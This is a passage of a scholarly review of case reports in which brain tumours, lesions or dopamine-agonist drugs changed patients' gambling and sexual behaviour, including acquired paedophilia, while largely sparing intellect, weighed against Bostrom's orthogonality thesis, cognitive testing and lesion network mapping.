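# Brain lesions and drugs that change what patients want while sparing intellect

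## What counts as a change in goals, and what counts as intact intellect

Some brain injuries and drugs change what a person pursues but leave intact most of the abilities that psychologists test. Neurologists have reported such changes in sexual behaviour, gambling, eating and long-standing attachments. These reports matter to doctors who prescribe the drugs and to courts that try the patients. They also bear on the philosophical question of how far a person's intelligence determines what they want.

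A 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia, who remembered no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life, began to collect pornography, much of it showing children, and then made advances towards his young stepdaughter. Doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. The behaviour faded after surgeons removed the tumour and began to return about a year later, when part of it grew back, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. A 41-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, called "Derrick" in Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?*, had never gambled. Within two months of starting a dopamine agonist, a drug that directly stimulates the brain's dopamine receptors, he felt a strong urge to gamble, and he lost $5,000 on the internet in a few months. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos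 and colleagues, 2005) describes eleven patients, including him, all on ordinary therapeutic doses.

The teacher committed a crime while he had a brain tumour, and Derrick took up a legal pastime while taking a prescribed drug. Neither man had obviously become less intelligent, though CBS News's description of the teacher as "charming and intelligent" is a reporter's impression and no substitute for a test score. The tumour and the drug may have given the men new goals, weakened their self-control, or strengthened desires they already had.

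### The orthogonality thesis

Patients whose goals change while their intellect stays intact might illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the goal. He was writing about artificial minds, and one of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to become stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

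One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Bostrom's reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs motivate only when some desire is also present. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, since a strong enough standing desire could outweigh any motivation the beliefs supplied. It could also hold if some goals are unreasonable. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so will choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and observes only that the man could still plan impeccably. Likewise, a patient may want something absurd or ruinous without being any worse at working out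 how to get it.

Healthy people differ in intelligence and in what they want, but they also differ in upbringing, temperament and much else, so it is hard to learn from comparing them whether goals and intelligence can vary separately. A patient can be compared with himself. If his goals change while his intelligence stays the same, then the two have varied separately in at least one real brain. That would be a modest result, because the thesis covers almost any goal and every possible mind, and Bostrom himself regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among the possible ones. But the patient would be a real example, whereas the sand-counting machine is imagined. Whether a patient is such an example depends on what counts as a change in goals and what counts as intact intelligence.

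### Three senses of "goal"

A goal can be what someone's behaviour pursues, what the person feels as a desire, or what the person endorses on reflection. In ordinary life these occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant, and judges that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers have based rival theories of desire on each of these effects. Which theory is right may matter a good deal for a patient, though it hardly matters for Nora.

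Behaviour is the easiest of the three to document, because spouses, employers, banks and the police all keep track of it. It is also easy to infer too much from it. A woman with a stutter has a tendency to stutter, but no one supposes she wants to. The more careful action-based theories therefore count someone as desiring a thing only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about. By that standard, a patient who snatches food from a passing plate gives much weaker evidence of desire than one who invents an excuse, borrows money and drives to a casino, because the second patient is using his beliefs and plans to pursue a goal. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent may only "have" a motivation if it is integrated with the agent's decision-making.

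Felt desire covers craving, anticipated pleasure and recurring thoughts. It can exist for years without showing in behaviour, and usually only the patient can report it. "George", another of the eleven Parkinson's patients, was 63 and used to visit casinos about four times a year, never exceeding the limit he set himself. On a dopamine agonist he went two or three times a week and described an "incredible compulsion", even when he "logically knew it was time to quit".

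That last remark raises the issue of endorsement. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to be the one that moves you to act. Course notes from Pomona College describe his three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes his craving would not win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and wants to keep it. The wanton addict has no view about his craving and does whatever his strongest desire inclines him to do. All three might take the same drug at the same time, so their behaviour alone would not distinguish them, and perhaps their cravings would not either.

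George sounds like the unwilling addict. He seems to have kept endorsing his old limit. If so, his goals changed in what he did and felt, but not in what he endorsed. Other patients on the same kind of drug are different. The neurologist Friedman, in Psychiatric Times' *dopamine agonists pathologic gambling and parkinson disease*, observed that they do not find their gambling strange or see it as a problem, and do not mention it unless a doctor asks. Such a patient might be a willing addict or a wanton. To tell which, we would need to know whether he has any opinion about his own urge.

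### Final and instrumental goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, but much of what people pursue is instrumental, meaning that they want it as a means to something else. Instrumental goals change with beliefs. Someone who decides that the bus is unreliable starts wanting a bicycle, though his values haven't changed. So a patient who takes up a new pursuit doesn't necessarily have a new final goal.

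Consider a man whose history appears in *Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*. He had played cards with friends since he was 20, twice a week, with small losses. At 52, while taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole, he switched to slot machines, played alone and through the night, and within months had compromised his family's income. Did his final goal change? If he had played cards for the company, then the slot machines served something else entirely. If he had always played for the thrill of a win, then an old final goal had found a more expensive outlet. His behaviour fits either account. (He is not a clean case in any event, since he also hoarded rubbish and had psychotic symptoms.)

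Most of the literature on these patients makes better sense if people can want many things for their own sake, including the welfare of their children, and can therefore gain or lose a final goal. Psychological hedonists hold instead that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. On their view, a tumour or drug that left the wish for pleasure in place could change what pleases a patient but could not give him a new final goal. The teacher's explanation to his doctors, that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, fits this view. One practical check is whether a patient keeps pursuing something after it has stopped serving its supposed purpose. A gambler who keeps playing when he knows he should leave is probably not doing it for the money. Asking him why he plays is worth doing but may not settle the matter, because, as Bostrom remarks, people often do not know precisely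 what their final goals are.

Goal content, meaning what a person pursues, also differs from the strength or skill with which they pursue it. Strength is hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well, and who is readier to act on that wish when wide awake and cheerful than when sleepy and low. The wish presumably stays equally strong while the person's readiness to act on it varies. A patient who suddenly does far more of something might therefore want it more, or might want it as much as before but act on the desire more easily.

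### Five readings of a changed patient

These distinctions give five possible explanations for a change in what a patient pursues. He may have acquired a desire he never had (new desire). He may have had the desire all along but held it back until the injury (released desire). He may now more strongly desire something he already enjoyed in moderation (strengthened desire). He may have stopped caring about something that used to deter him, such as harm to other people (lost concern). Or he may want and care about the same things as before but now be unable to stop himself from acting on his desires (weakened control).

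| Reading | Earlier history | Breadth of the change | Insight | Distress | Reversal on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New desire | No trace, even in private fantasy | Narrow: one object or activity | May notice that the desire is new | Alarm at a foreign urge, or none if he endorses it | The desire itself goes |
| Released desire | Signs of the same interest, perhaps hidden | Narrow, or a few old temptations | Recognises the urge as familiar | Shame at acting on it | The acts stop and the private urge remains |
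| Strengthened desire | The same pursuit in moderation | One reward, or several at once | Often knows it is excessive | Craving and struggle | Returns to the old level |
| Lost concern | Used to refrain because others mattered | Wide wherever others could be hurt | Can state the rule, gives it little weight | Little guilt | Guilt and sympathy return |
| Weakened control | Used to resist the same urges | Wide: speech, temper, spending, eating | Regrets the acts | High, often after the event | Restraint returns in many areas together |

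The readings have very different consequences for the orthogonality thesis. A new desire adds a goal, and a loss of concern removes one if the patient used to care about other people for their own sake. A strengthened desire keeps the same goals but changes their weights. Released desire and weakened control need not change the patient's goals at all. Combinations are probably common.

No single sign proves that a patient's goals have changed. Earlier history seems the best evidence, but it can't distinguish a man who was secretly attracted to children for forty years and never acted on it from a man who was not. One of the teacher's neurologists allowed that the tumour might have released urges that were there before, and added, "we just don't know". Mendez and colleagues (2000), in *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, similarly suggested that a brain disease that raises sexual drive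 in general may unmask a predisposition, as in two professional men with late-life sexual interest in boys. History can be a little more informative with Parkinson's patients. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* cites the usual description of them as cautious, industrious and slow-tempered, so a sudden taste for casinos stands out. But this describes a group, and any one patient may have been an exception.

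Disinhibition is a general loss of restraint that shows in many kinds of behaviour at once, so checking how many kinds have changed helps to identify it. Six of the eleven patients in the series by Dodd and colleagues, including George, had strong urges to do things besides gamble, such as eat, drink, have sex and shop. George's other urges make it less likely that he had acquired a desire for gambling specifically. They could reflect weakened control, a stronger appetite for rewards of every kind, or mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy in which people often gamble and which drugs that boost dopamine can set off.

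Insight can mean several things. The teacher knew that what he was doing was wrong but thought there was nothing wrong with him, his neurologist Russell Swerdlow told reporters. A patient can therefore know the moral rule without noticing that he has changed. He can also notice the change without ever connecting it with his tablets. A report that a patient "had insight" is of limited use unless it specifies which of these things he knew.

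If the behaviour stops once the tumour is removed or the drug is withdrawn, that is good evidence that the tumour or drug caused the change. It is rather poor evidence about which change occurred, because all five readings predict that the behaviour will stop. What the patient says he wants afterwards is more useful. When George stopped taking his dopamine agonist, his longings went within two days, "like a light switch being turned off". He described losing an urge, whereas a man who had regained control might have described an urge he could now resist. Together with his earlier, moderate gambling, this favours the reading that the drug strengthened a desire.

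Lowering the dose doesn't always reverse the change. Callesen, Hansen and colleagues (2013), in *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson's Disease*, followed a 56-year-old man who had gambled for recreation and then pathologically for eleven years. Three years later, his doctors had cut his total dopamine medication by almost four-fifths. His symptoms had eased, but he was still gambling four hours a day. This doesn't rule out the drug as a cause, because he was still taking a smaller dose of a dopamine agonist, and after so many years a habit may outlast whatever started it.

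Frontal damage can also produce apathy, a general loss of drive and initiative, which *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* mentions alongside disinhibition. Apathy differs from the conditions above because an apathetic patient pursues less of everything rather than pursuing something else.

### The brain regions involved

These cases often involve four parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex are overlapping regions on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, and they help a person compare the value of different options. The teacher's tumour was in this area, which a University of Virginia summary of his case links to judgment, impulse control and social behaviour. Those functions span several of the five readings, so we can't tell from the location of the damage which one is right. The amygdala, a small cluster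 of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps give things emotional significance, especially threats. The striatum is deeper, near the centre of the brain. Its upper (dorsal) part is more involved in movement and habit, and its lower (ventral) part in reward.

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that acts on both parts of the striatum. In early Parkinson's disease, the dorsal striatum is short of dopamine, while the ventral striatum, which is concerned with reward, is relatively well supplied. Callesen and colleagues explain gambling by patients on these drugs by suggesting that a dose large enough to restore movement may overstimulate the ventral striatum. Some philosophers would say that the drug is acting on desire itself. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the brain's mechanism for learning from reward, in which dopamine is central, and treats pleasure and behaviour as mere effects.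 That is a minority view, and someone who defines desire by action or by pleasure would describe the same chemistry as one cause of desire among others.

### What the tests measure

"Intellect" here means the abilities that IQ, memory, language and reasoning tests measure. A claim that a patient's intellect is intact is only as reliable as the tests used to support it.

An IQ test is a battery of short tasks. In the widely used Wechsler scales, an adult defines words, repeats strings of digits, copies patterns with blocks and matches symbols at speed. The examiner compares the total with the scores of people of the same age, whose average is set at 100. Part of the score depends on stored knowledge, such as vocabulary, which often holds up after a brain injury. The score also has to be compared with the patient's earlier level, because 100 would be a serious loss for someone who used to score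 125. Few people have taken an IQ test before they fall ill, so clinicians usually estimate the earlier level from schooling, occupation or reading ability.

Tests of fluid intelligence aim to measure the ability to solve new problems, as distinct from what a person already knows. In the standard format, the patient sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks which of several candidates completes the pattern. These tests come closer to measuring what Bostrom means by intelligence, but they still fall some way short because the examiner sets the problem, there is one right answer, and nothing the patient cares about depends on solving it.

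Executive tests assess planning, switching between rules and holding back a ready response. In the Stroop test, for example, the patient sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink color. Cognitive estimation tests ask for sensible guesses at quantities that few people know exactly, and the examiner notes how bizarre the answers are. The Frontal Assessment Battery combines several short executive tasks and takes about ten minutes at the bedside.

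The Iowa Gambling Task is meant to be closer to real decisions. The player makes 100 choices from four decks of cards. Two decks pay large sums immediately but occasionally impose even larger losses, so choosing them loses money over time. The other two pay less but have smaller losses, and choosing them makes money over time. The score is the number of choices from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. Patients with frontal damage and pathological gamblers have tended to prefer the bad decks, though the task does not identify every gambler. The man Callesen and colleagues followed scored 14. Four Parkinson's patients who did not gamble averaged 17.5, with scores ranging from −8 to 62.

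A more basic difficulty with the task is that its score doesn't distinguish a failure of intellect from a fact about the player's goals. A player might score low because he never worked out which decks lose money, or because he worked it out and likes big wins anyway.

Brief screening tests are much cruder. Clinicians use the best known, the Mini-Mental State Examination, to look for dementia. It takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30 on tasks such as giving the date, remembering three words and copying a figure. Most healthy adults score near the top, so a high score rules out gross impairment but is little help in detecting a smaller decline in a clever person.

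*Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* shows how much the choice of test can matter. The patient's memory, language, attention, abstract reasoning and visuospatial skills were preserved, he passed the Frontal Assessment Battery, and even his score on an impulsiveness questionnaire was normal. But he showed mild interference on the Stroop test, gave abnormally bizarre cognitive estimates, and finished the Iowa Gambling Task slightly positive without developing an advantageous strategy. A doctor who gave only the first group of tests could reasonably have called him cognitively intact. The tests he had trouble with require judgment under uncertainty, which is a fair part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it.

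Patients on dopamine drugs raise a separate problem. The Parkinson's Foundation's *Cognitive Changes* explains that the disease itself can slow memory and thinking. Testing is therefore needed to establish that someone like Derrick has an intact intellect, ideally both on and off the drug, or against other people who have had the disease for as long and do not gamble.

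## Case reports of sexual behaviour towards children after brain damage

Clinicians use the term "acquired paedophilia" for sexual interest in children, or sexual behaviour towards them, that first appears with a brain disorder. The term can therefore apply to a man who acts sexually towards children without any lasting attraction to them. Almost everything known about the condition comes from reports on single patients, of whom the Virginia schoolteacher is probably the most famous.

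### The schoolteacher

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, two of the neurologists who saw him, published the case in 2003. Pinto (2003) interviewed both for *Putting the Brain On Trial*. In 2000 the man secretly began using pornography, and he was also paying for sex. He told his doctors he had never done either before. When his wife learned of his advances towards his stepdaughter, she threw him out and called the police. A court convicted him of child molestation. Doctors gave him drugs meant to suppress his sex drive, and a judge ordered him to complete a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction or go to jail. The programme expelled him for asking staff and other participants for sex.

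The night before his sentencing, he went to the hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. He was also contemplating suicide, according to CBS News. Burns recalled some suspicion that he was inventing symptoms to avoid court. In the hospital he propositioned nurses and female doctors, sometimes while talking to his own doctor, and did not care that he had wet himself. He also couldn't write or copy drawings normally. An MRI then showed the tumour, which had taken over the right orbitofrontal cortex.

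Surgeons removed the tumour and the symptoms went away. The man passed the programme on his second attempt and eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. Then the headaches returned and he began looking at pornography again. Pinto dates this to seven months after the operation, CBS News to about a year after. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown. Surgeons removed it in 2002, and the behaviour stopped again.

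The teacher was seriously ill, though people often describe him as a healthy man whom a tumour turned into a paedophile. He had constructional apraxia, an inability to copy or assemble figures despite working eyes and hands. The block task in the Wechsler scales requires the same ability, so he would probably have lost points on an IQ test. Neither news account mentions an IQ, memory or reasoning score. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists his moral reasoning as spared, but also reports illegible writing, poor balance and incontinence. He knew that his acts were wrong, but this does not show that his intellect was intact.

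The short version also leaves out that he pursued adults, including prostitutes, nurses and the people in his treatment programme. That range suggests a stronger sex drive or weaker control more than a specific new interest in children. But weaker control can't fully explain his behaviour. In the early months he hid what he was doing, so he could still choose when to act, and he was already seeking out images of children. Swerdlow described a progression from a fascination with pornography to worse symptoms as the tumour grew. His desires seem to have changed in some way before his control collapsed.

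Burns and Swerdlow both allowed that the tumour might have released an existing interest in children, Swerdlow in the Los Angeles Times' *Many researchers taking a different view of pedophilia*. George Thomas, a philosopher whom Pinto interviewed, went further, arguing that the man "had to have the impulse somewhere within him" because most people have no impulse to molest children. But Thomas assumed that a tumour can't produce a desire, which is the point in dispute. The only evidence that the interest was new is the man's own word and the lack of any earlier complaint against him.

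He does not seem to have endorsed the urges, at least by the end. He feared what he might do to his landlady, and after the diagnosis he was relieved to learn that he was not the "evil" person he had thought he was. In this respect he was more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than the willing one.

A single recovery after surgery would have been fairly weak evidence that the tumour was responsible. When the surgeons first operated, the man was facing prison and about to get a second chance at treatment, and either could have changed his behaviour. The relapse makes those explanations much less likely. He had finished the programme and had every reason to behave, yet he went back to pornography before a scan found the regrowth, although his headaches may have made him suspect it. Psychologists who experiment on single subjects deliberately apply a treatment, withdraw it and apply it again,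 because a coincidence would have to recur at every change to produce the same pattern. In this case, the behaviour appeared and disappeared with the tumour twice.

Even the relapse doesn't establish what happened to the desire behind the behaviour. CBS News reported that his urges, as well as his acts, subsided after each operation. If accurate, this counts against weakened control as the whole explanation. But his liberty and his marriage depended on his being cured, so he had good reason to say the urges had gone whether or not they had.

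### The paediatrician

Giuseppe Sartori and colleagues published a similar Italian case in 2016 and summarised it for general readers in Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*. The man was a respected children's doctor, married for over 40 years. Over about two years he became irritable, stole postcards from museum shops, took thousands of photographs a day, and cried or laughed for no reason. Someone then caught him behaving sexually towards a young girl in the doctor's office of a kindergarten, with the door wide open. He did not seem to grasp how serious this was.

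Doctors found a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumour of the bone at the base of the skull. Sartori and colleagues proposed that the tumour changed whom he found attractive by displacing the hypothalamus, a small structure that helps regulate hormones and basic drives. They attributed his lack of restraint and his inability to understand other people's feelings to the tumour's pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex. All his symptoms, including the urges, receded after surgery.

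Test results support the second half of this explanation. Before the operation he did badly on tests of moral reasoning, recognising emotions and suppressing an obvious answer, and he played the Iowa Gambling Task much as patients with ventromedial frontal damage do. Afterwards these deficits receded and he condemned his own conduct. These findings fit both a loss of concern and weakened control. The evidence for the claim about attraction is much weaker, because Sartori and colleagues inferred it from the tumour's position. His abstract thinking was also impaired, so he is not an example of spared intellect.

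Sartori and one of his co-authors had been consultants for the defence. The opposing experts, looking at the same scan, thought the tumour was growing downwards and pressing on the brainstem. They also thought it had not destroyed his ability to see that the acts were wrong. The judge sentenced him to five years. The defence consultants' reply was fairly persuasive on the anatomy, since his double vision and tunnel vision point to pressure on the optic nerves above the tumour. But the court also found that he had photographed and filmed some of the abuse, which is hard to explain as a series of sudden impulses. His tumour also did not regrow, so his case lacks the repeated switching that makes the teacher's case so convincing.

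### Two men with earlier histories

The best evidence that brain damage can release desire comes from the two patients in *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*. One was a 60-year-old former college professor who for 18 months had followed children home from school in his car and tried to touch them. He also ate other people's food, photographed the sunset every night, and at one point had collected 28 umbrellas belonging to other people. The second was a 67-year-old artist who had spent 18 months in jail for molesting a 14-year-old boy. He had talked incessantly about girlfriends for two years or more, and he flirted with the women who examined him.

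Neither man had a known history of molesting children until the doctors interviewed the families at length. The professor's relatives then said that he had molested his own son about 35 years earlier, though the son would not discuss it. The artist's son told the doctors that his father had molested him 30 years earlier. If these accounts are true, illness did not cause either man's attraction to children.

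Brain scans of both men showed low activity in the right temporal lobe. Mendez and colleagues therefore attributed the men's raised sexual drive to temporal lobe disease, and thought this drive had unmasked their predisposition. They thought loss of restraint from frontal damage was a less likely cause, because frontal damage usually leads to sexual remarks and seldom to a real increase in desire. Their explanation combines two of the five readings, with a stronger sex drive releasing an old interest.

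The professor had frontotemporal dementia, a poor memory, and IQ subtest scores that were low for someone of his education. The artist had narrower mental losses. His memory was markedly impaired, and he scored 24 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, with all six lost points on memory and orientation questions. But he could copy figures and interpret proverbs normally, and yearly tests over three years found no decline. During those three years, police charged him with molesting a five-year-old boy.

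### The best-preserved intellect

The case of a 59-year-old man with Parkinson's disease comes closest to showing a change in what a person wants while the intellect stays intact. After a pallidotomy, in which surgeons destroyed part of a movement-related structure deep in the right side of his brain, he made constant sexual demands on his wife, approached her friends, used prostitutes and pornography, and touched his five-year-old granddaughter inappropriately. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, notes that the man's attention and executive functions were excellent and that his impulsiveness seemed confined to sex. He had no recorded earlier interest in children, and he retained insight into his behaviour.

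Strengthened desire explains his behaviour better than a general loss of control, which should have shown on the executive tests or elsewhere in his life. But the surgical lesion may not have been the cause, because he was also taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole, and drugs of that class can cause compulsive sexual behaviour in patients who have had no operation. His attention and executive function were excellent, but these are only part of intellect, and Joyal gives no IQ or memory score for him.

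Patients can score normally on cognitive tests and still have serious deficits. Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori (2018), in *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia*, describe a retired tradesman in his seventies who twice touched boys sexually, the second time in a cinema. His general cognition and memory tested normal, but he could not explain the difference between a child and a dwarf. For someone accused of offences against children, that failure of reasoning matters more than a normal memory score. He also had severe trouble with attention, inhibiting impulses and foreseeing the consequences of his actions. The doctors diagnosed possible behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia.

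### Sixty-four cases together

Joyal searched the literature up to June 2021 and found 64 cases in 29 publications. All but one of the patients were men, and the behaviour began at an average age of almost 53. Ordinary paedophilia, which clinicians call developmental or idiopathic, usually appears in adolescence or early adulthood.

The total of 64 cases is less substantial than it sounds. Twenty-four come from a single 1947 report on people with the after-effects of encephalitis lethargica, an inflammation of the brain that left many survivors with parkinsonism. Joyal could not record ages or earlier sexual interests for those 24. Earlier sexual interests were known for only 26 of the 64 patients, of whom 21 had shown no interest in children and five had.

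Twenty-one of the 26 patients had no recorded earlier interest in children, which counts against the idea that these men were all concealed paedophiles. But "no earlier interest" generally means none that the patient admitted or the family knew of. The professor and the artist would have been classed the same way if their doctors had not questioned the relatives so thoroughly. Doctors may also be more likely to publish a case when the behaviour seems new.

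Most of the patients also committed other impulsive acts, sexual and non-sexual, and Joyal concludes that the cases reflect disinhibition or a raised sex drive rather than a true change of sexual interest. Several neurological patients seem to have been diagnosed with paedophilic disorder although nobody had shown that they had fantasies about children or preferred them, because under the American criteria repeated sexual behaviour towards children over six months is enough for the diagnosis.

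Scarpazza and colleagues (2021) examined 19 cases, most of them also in Joyal's collection, and judged that every patient showed a general loss of impulse control. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Joyal's table lists no non-sexual impulsiveness for several of the same men, including the schoolteacher and the pallidotomy patient. Some of this is missing information, because the original doctors did not always ask. But the reviewers disagree about the pallidotomy patient, since Scarpazza and colleagues list him as disinhibited and Joyal thought his problem was limited to sex. Scarpazza and colleagues also found that moral judgement or social understanding was impaired in nine patients and spared in four, with no data on the other six.

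### What the experts agreed on

In *Acquired Pedophilia*, Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023) used the Delphi method to try to settle some of these questions. In this method, a panel votes on statements over several rounds and sees how the others voted. Thirteen people who had published cases voted first. The organisers then invited 560 journal editors, of whom 40 voted. A statement passed if at least 75% of each group agreed with it, and 63 passed.

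Twelve of the 13 case authors agreed that acquired and developmental paedophilia are distinct disorders, that the acquired form arises in people who never showed such interests before, and that these patients mostly act from poor impulse control. The panel also accepted that these patients do not plan their offences or look for victims. Only seven of the 13 agreed that moral judgement is insufficient in most patients, and the statement passed only after the organisers softened it to say that moral judgement "might" be impaired. Twelve agreed that poor control and poor moral judgement can occur separately, so one patient may know the act is wrong but be unable to stop, while another may not see that it is wrong.

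The panel also agreed that acquired paedophilia cannot be the only symptom of a brain injury, and that these patients are likely to have other cognitive deficits. If so, a patient whose sexual goals changed while their intellect stayed fully intact would be an exception, and clinicians following the guidelines might doubt the diagnosis.

This is informed opinion and adds no new patients. The 13 panel members were voting on a condition they had themselves described, and Swerdlow is one of the co-authors. Their profile also fits some well-known cases badly. It includes not looking for victims, but the professor followed children in his car for a year and a half. He had probably offended before, too, so he would not meet the panel's definition of acquired paedophilia, although the 2021 study includes both him and the artist among its 19 cases.

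For anyone who wants to know whether brain damage can create a goal, the most important fact about a patient is whether he had an earlier, unacted-on interest in children. That interest has little legal importance, because courts mostly need to know whether he could understand and control what he did. Schincariol, Gatto and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing insanity in paedophilic disorder*, likewise propose assessing how far a condition affected the offender's self-determination.

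### Lesion network mapping

These patients have damage in very different places, including the frontal lobes, temporal lobes, hypothalamus and brainstem. Lesion network mapping tests whether scattered lesions linked to the same symptom connect to the same brain regions. The method appealed to researchers because it offered an explanation for how two distant lesions could cause the same condition, radiology researcher Janine Bijsterbosch said in The Transmitter's *methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

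The 2021 study by Scarpazza and colleagues used it as follows.

1. They drew each patient's lesion on a standard picture of the brain. For two patients they had the original scans, and for six they had images printed in the case reports. Four patients had frontotemporal dementia, which leaves no lesion with a clear edge, so the researchers gave them a mask built from other studies of that disease. They drew the remaining seven from written descriptions, with specialist advice where necessary.
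2. They took brain scans of 100 healthy people lying at rest. These scans record how activity rises and falls over several minutes at each of many thousands of points. For every lesion, the researchers measured how closely activity at that location in the healthy brains rose and fell with activity at every other point.
3. They averaged the correlations over the 100 people and kept only the points with a very strong statistical link to the lesion site. This gave each patient a map of the regions that the lesion would presumably have disturbed.
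4. They laid the 19 maps on top of each other and counted, at each point, how many patients' maps included it.

The lesions of 18 of the 19 patients (95%) belonged to a single network. It included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, part of the right temporal lobe, and the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, which lie on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with three smaller groups of 25 healthy people. They then searched a database of imaging experiments and found that tasks activating these regions were associated with understanding other people's minds, emotion and inhibiting actions. A separate analysis of 436 people with developmental paedophilia found no brain region that differed consistently from controls.

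Some of the overlap was inevitable. The four patients with dementia shared one mask, so their maps must have been identical. By the study's descriptions, 12 of the 19 patients had frontal damage, and a lesion in or near the orbitofrontal cortex will naturally be connected with that region. The involvement of regions at the back of the brain is more surprising, because almost none of the patients had damage there.

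That part is also the most vulnerable to a recent criticism of the method. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (*Nature Neuroscience*), re-examined data from several studies because the published networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy looked so alike. According to VU Amsterdam, where van den Heuvel works, they concluded that the networks look alike because the method keeps sampling the same standard map of connections. Even randomly generated brain changes led to the same general network.

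A little algebra makes the worry clearer. Divide the brain into *N* regions and let *C<sub>ij</sub>* be the correlation between regions *i* and *j* in healthy people. A lesion's map gives each region *i* its average correlation with the damaged regions. If we average the maps of many patients, region *i* scores

*M<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *C<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all the damage that falls in region *j*. Suppose the lesions are scattered widely. Then every *w<sub>j</sub>* is close to 1/*N*, and *M<sub>i</sub>* is close to region *i*'s average correlation with the whole brain. That number depends on the healthy volunteers and has nothing to do with the patients' symptom. Regions with many strong connections will score highly whatever the symptom is, and the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex are among the best connected in the brain.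 Scarpazza and colleagues applied a cut-off before combining their maps, and their lesions were not scattered evenly, so the formula describes their study only roughly. But it shows how a network could emerge from 19 lesions that had nothing important in common.

Researchers still use the method. Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers that used it, initially had doubts about how similar the maps were but became convinced that the results were real, according to The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. He and his colleagues recently completed clinical trials that use such maps to choose treatment targets for anxiety and depression. If treating the network mapped to a symptom relieved that symptom and treating another network did not, that would be good evidence for the map. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui,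 Zhu and colleagues defend a version of the method that they say can distinguish between symptoms.

Even if the method is sound, a convincing study would also need to map lesions of similar size and position from patients who never behaved sexually towards children, and show that their network was different. The 2021 analysis made no such comparison. For now, its network adds little to the case reports, which already suggested that frontal damage is common in these patients and that many of them have trouble with self-control and with understanding others.

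### Where the attraction comes from

Scarpazza and colleagues also argued from their network that poor impulse control and poor social understanding are together enough to produce the behaviour, though neither is enough alone. They suggested that if both abilities have to fail, the damage is less likely to have merely released a hidden attraction, but added that this needs further study.

The argument has two weaknesses. The teacher's moral reasoning was spared, as it was in three other patients, so the behaviour evidently doesn't require a failure of moral understanding. More importantly, losing control or concern explains why a man doesn't resist an attraction to children, but not why he has one. A man without that attraction could lose all restraint and sympathy and still have no reason to approach a child sexually.

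Joyal offers a way round this, using a model of sexual arousal in which inhibition works at several stages. An early stage lowers the sexual value of an unsuitable person, so that arousal doesn't develop, and a later one stops a person from acting on arousal. If the early stage fails, a patient may start to respond sexually to people he would not previously have seen in that way. Joyal classes this as disinhibition, but in the terms used here it would be partly a change in felt desire, because the patient would now want something he did not want before, even if he had no particular preference for it. The schoolteacher's case roughly fits this account, since he pursued nearly everyone around him as well as images of children.

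Two facts make it doubtful that disinhibition alone explains this behaviour. The vast majority of people with brain disease never behave in this way. And as Joyal points out, only one of the 64 patients was a woman, although women suffer the same kinds of damage and should be disinhibited by it too. Developmental paedophilia is also far more common in men, so the damage may act on a predisposition that some men already have. The imbalance might equally reflect a difference between men and women in sex drive, or in how often courts or neurologists learn of such behaviour.

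As a group, the cases best fit weakened control and a stronger sex drive. Some, such as the paediatrician's, also fit lost concern, and a few, such as the artist's, fit released desire. The teacher and the paediatrician may have developed a wholly new and specific attraction to children, but nobody has demonstrated one. To do so, doctors would need to know what a patient fantasised about and responded to before the illness, during it and after treatment. Joyal notes that published reports seldom mention fantasies. The expert panel considered a reaction-time test that might help show whether an interest had begun late in life, but did not endorse it.

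## Focal brain damage that adds or removes a single passion

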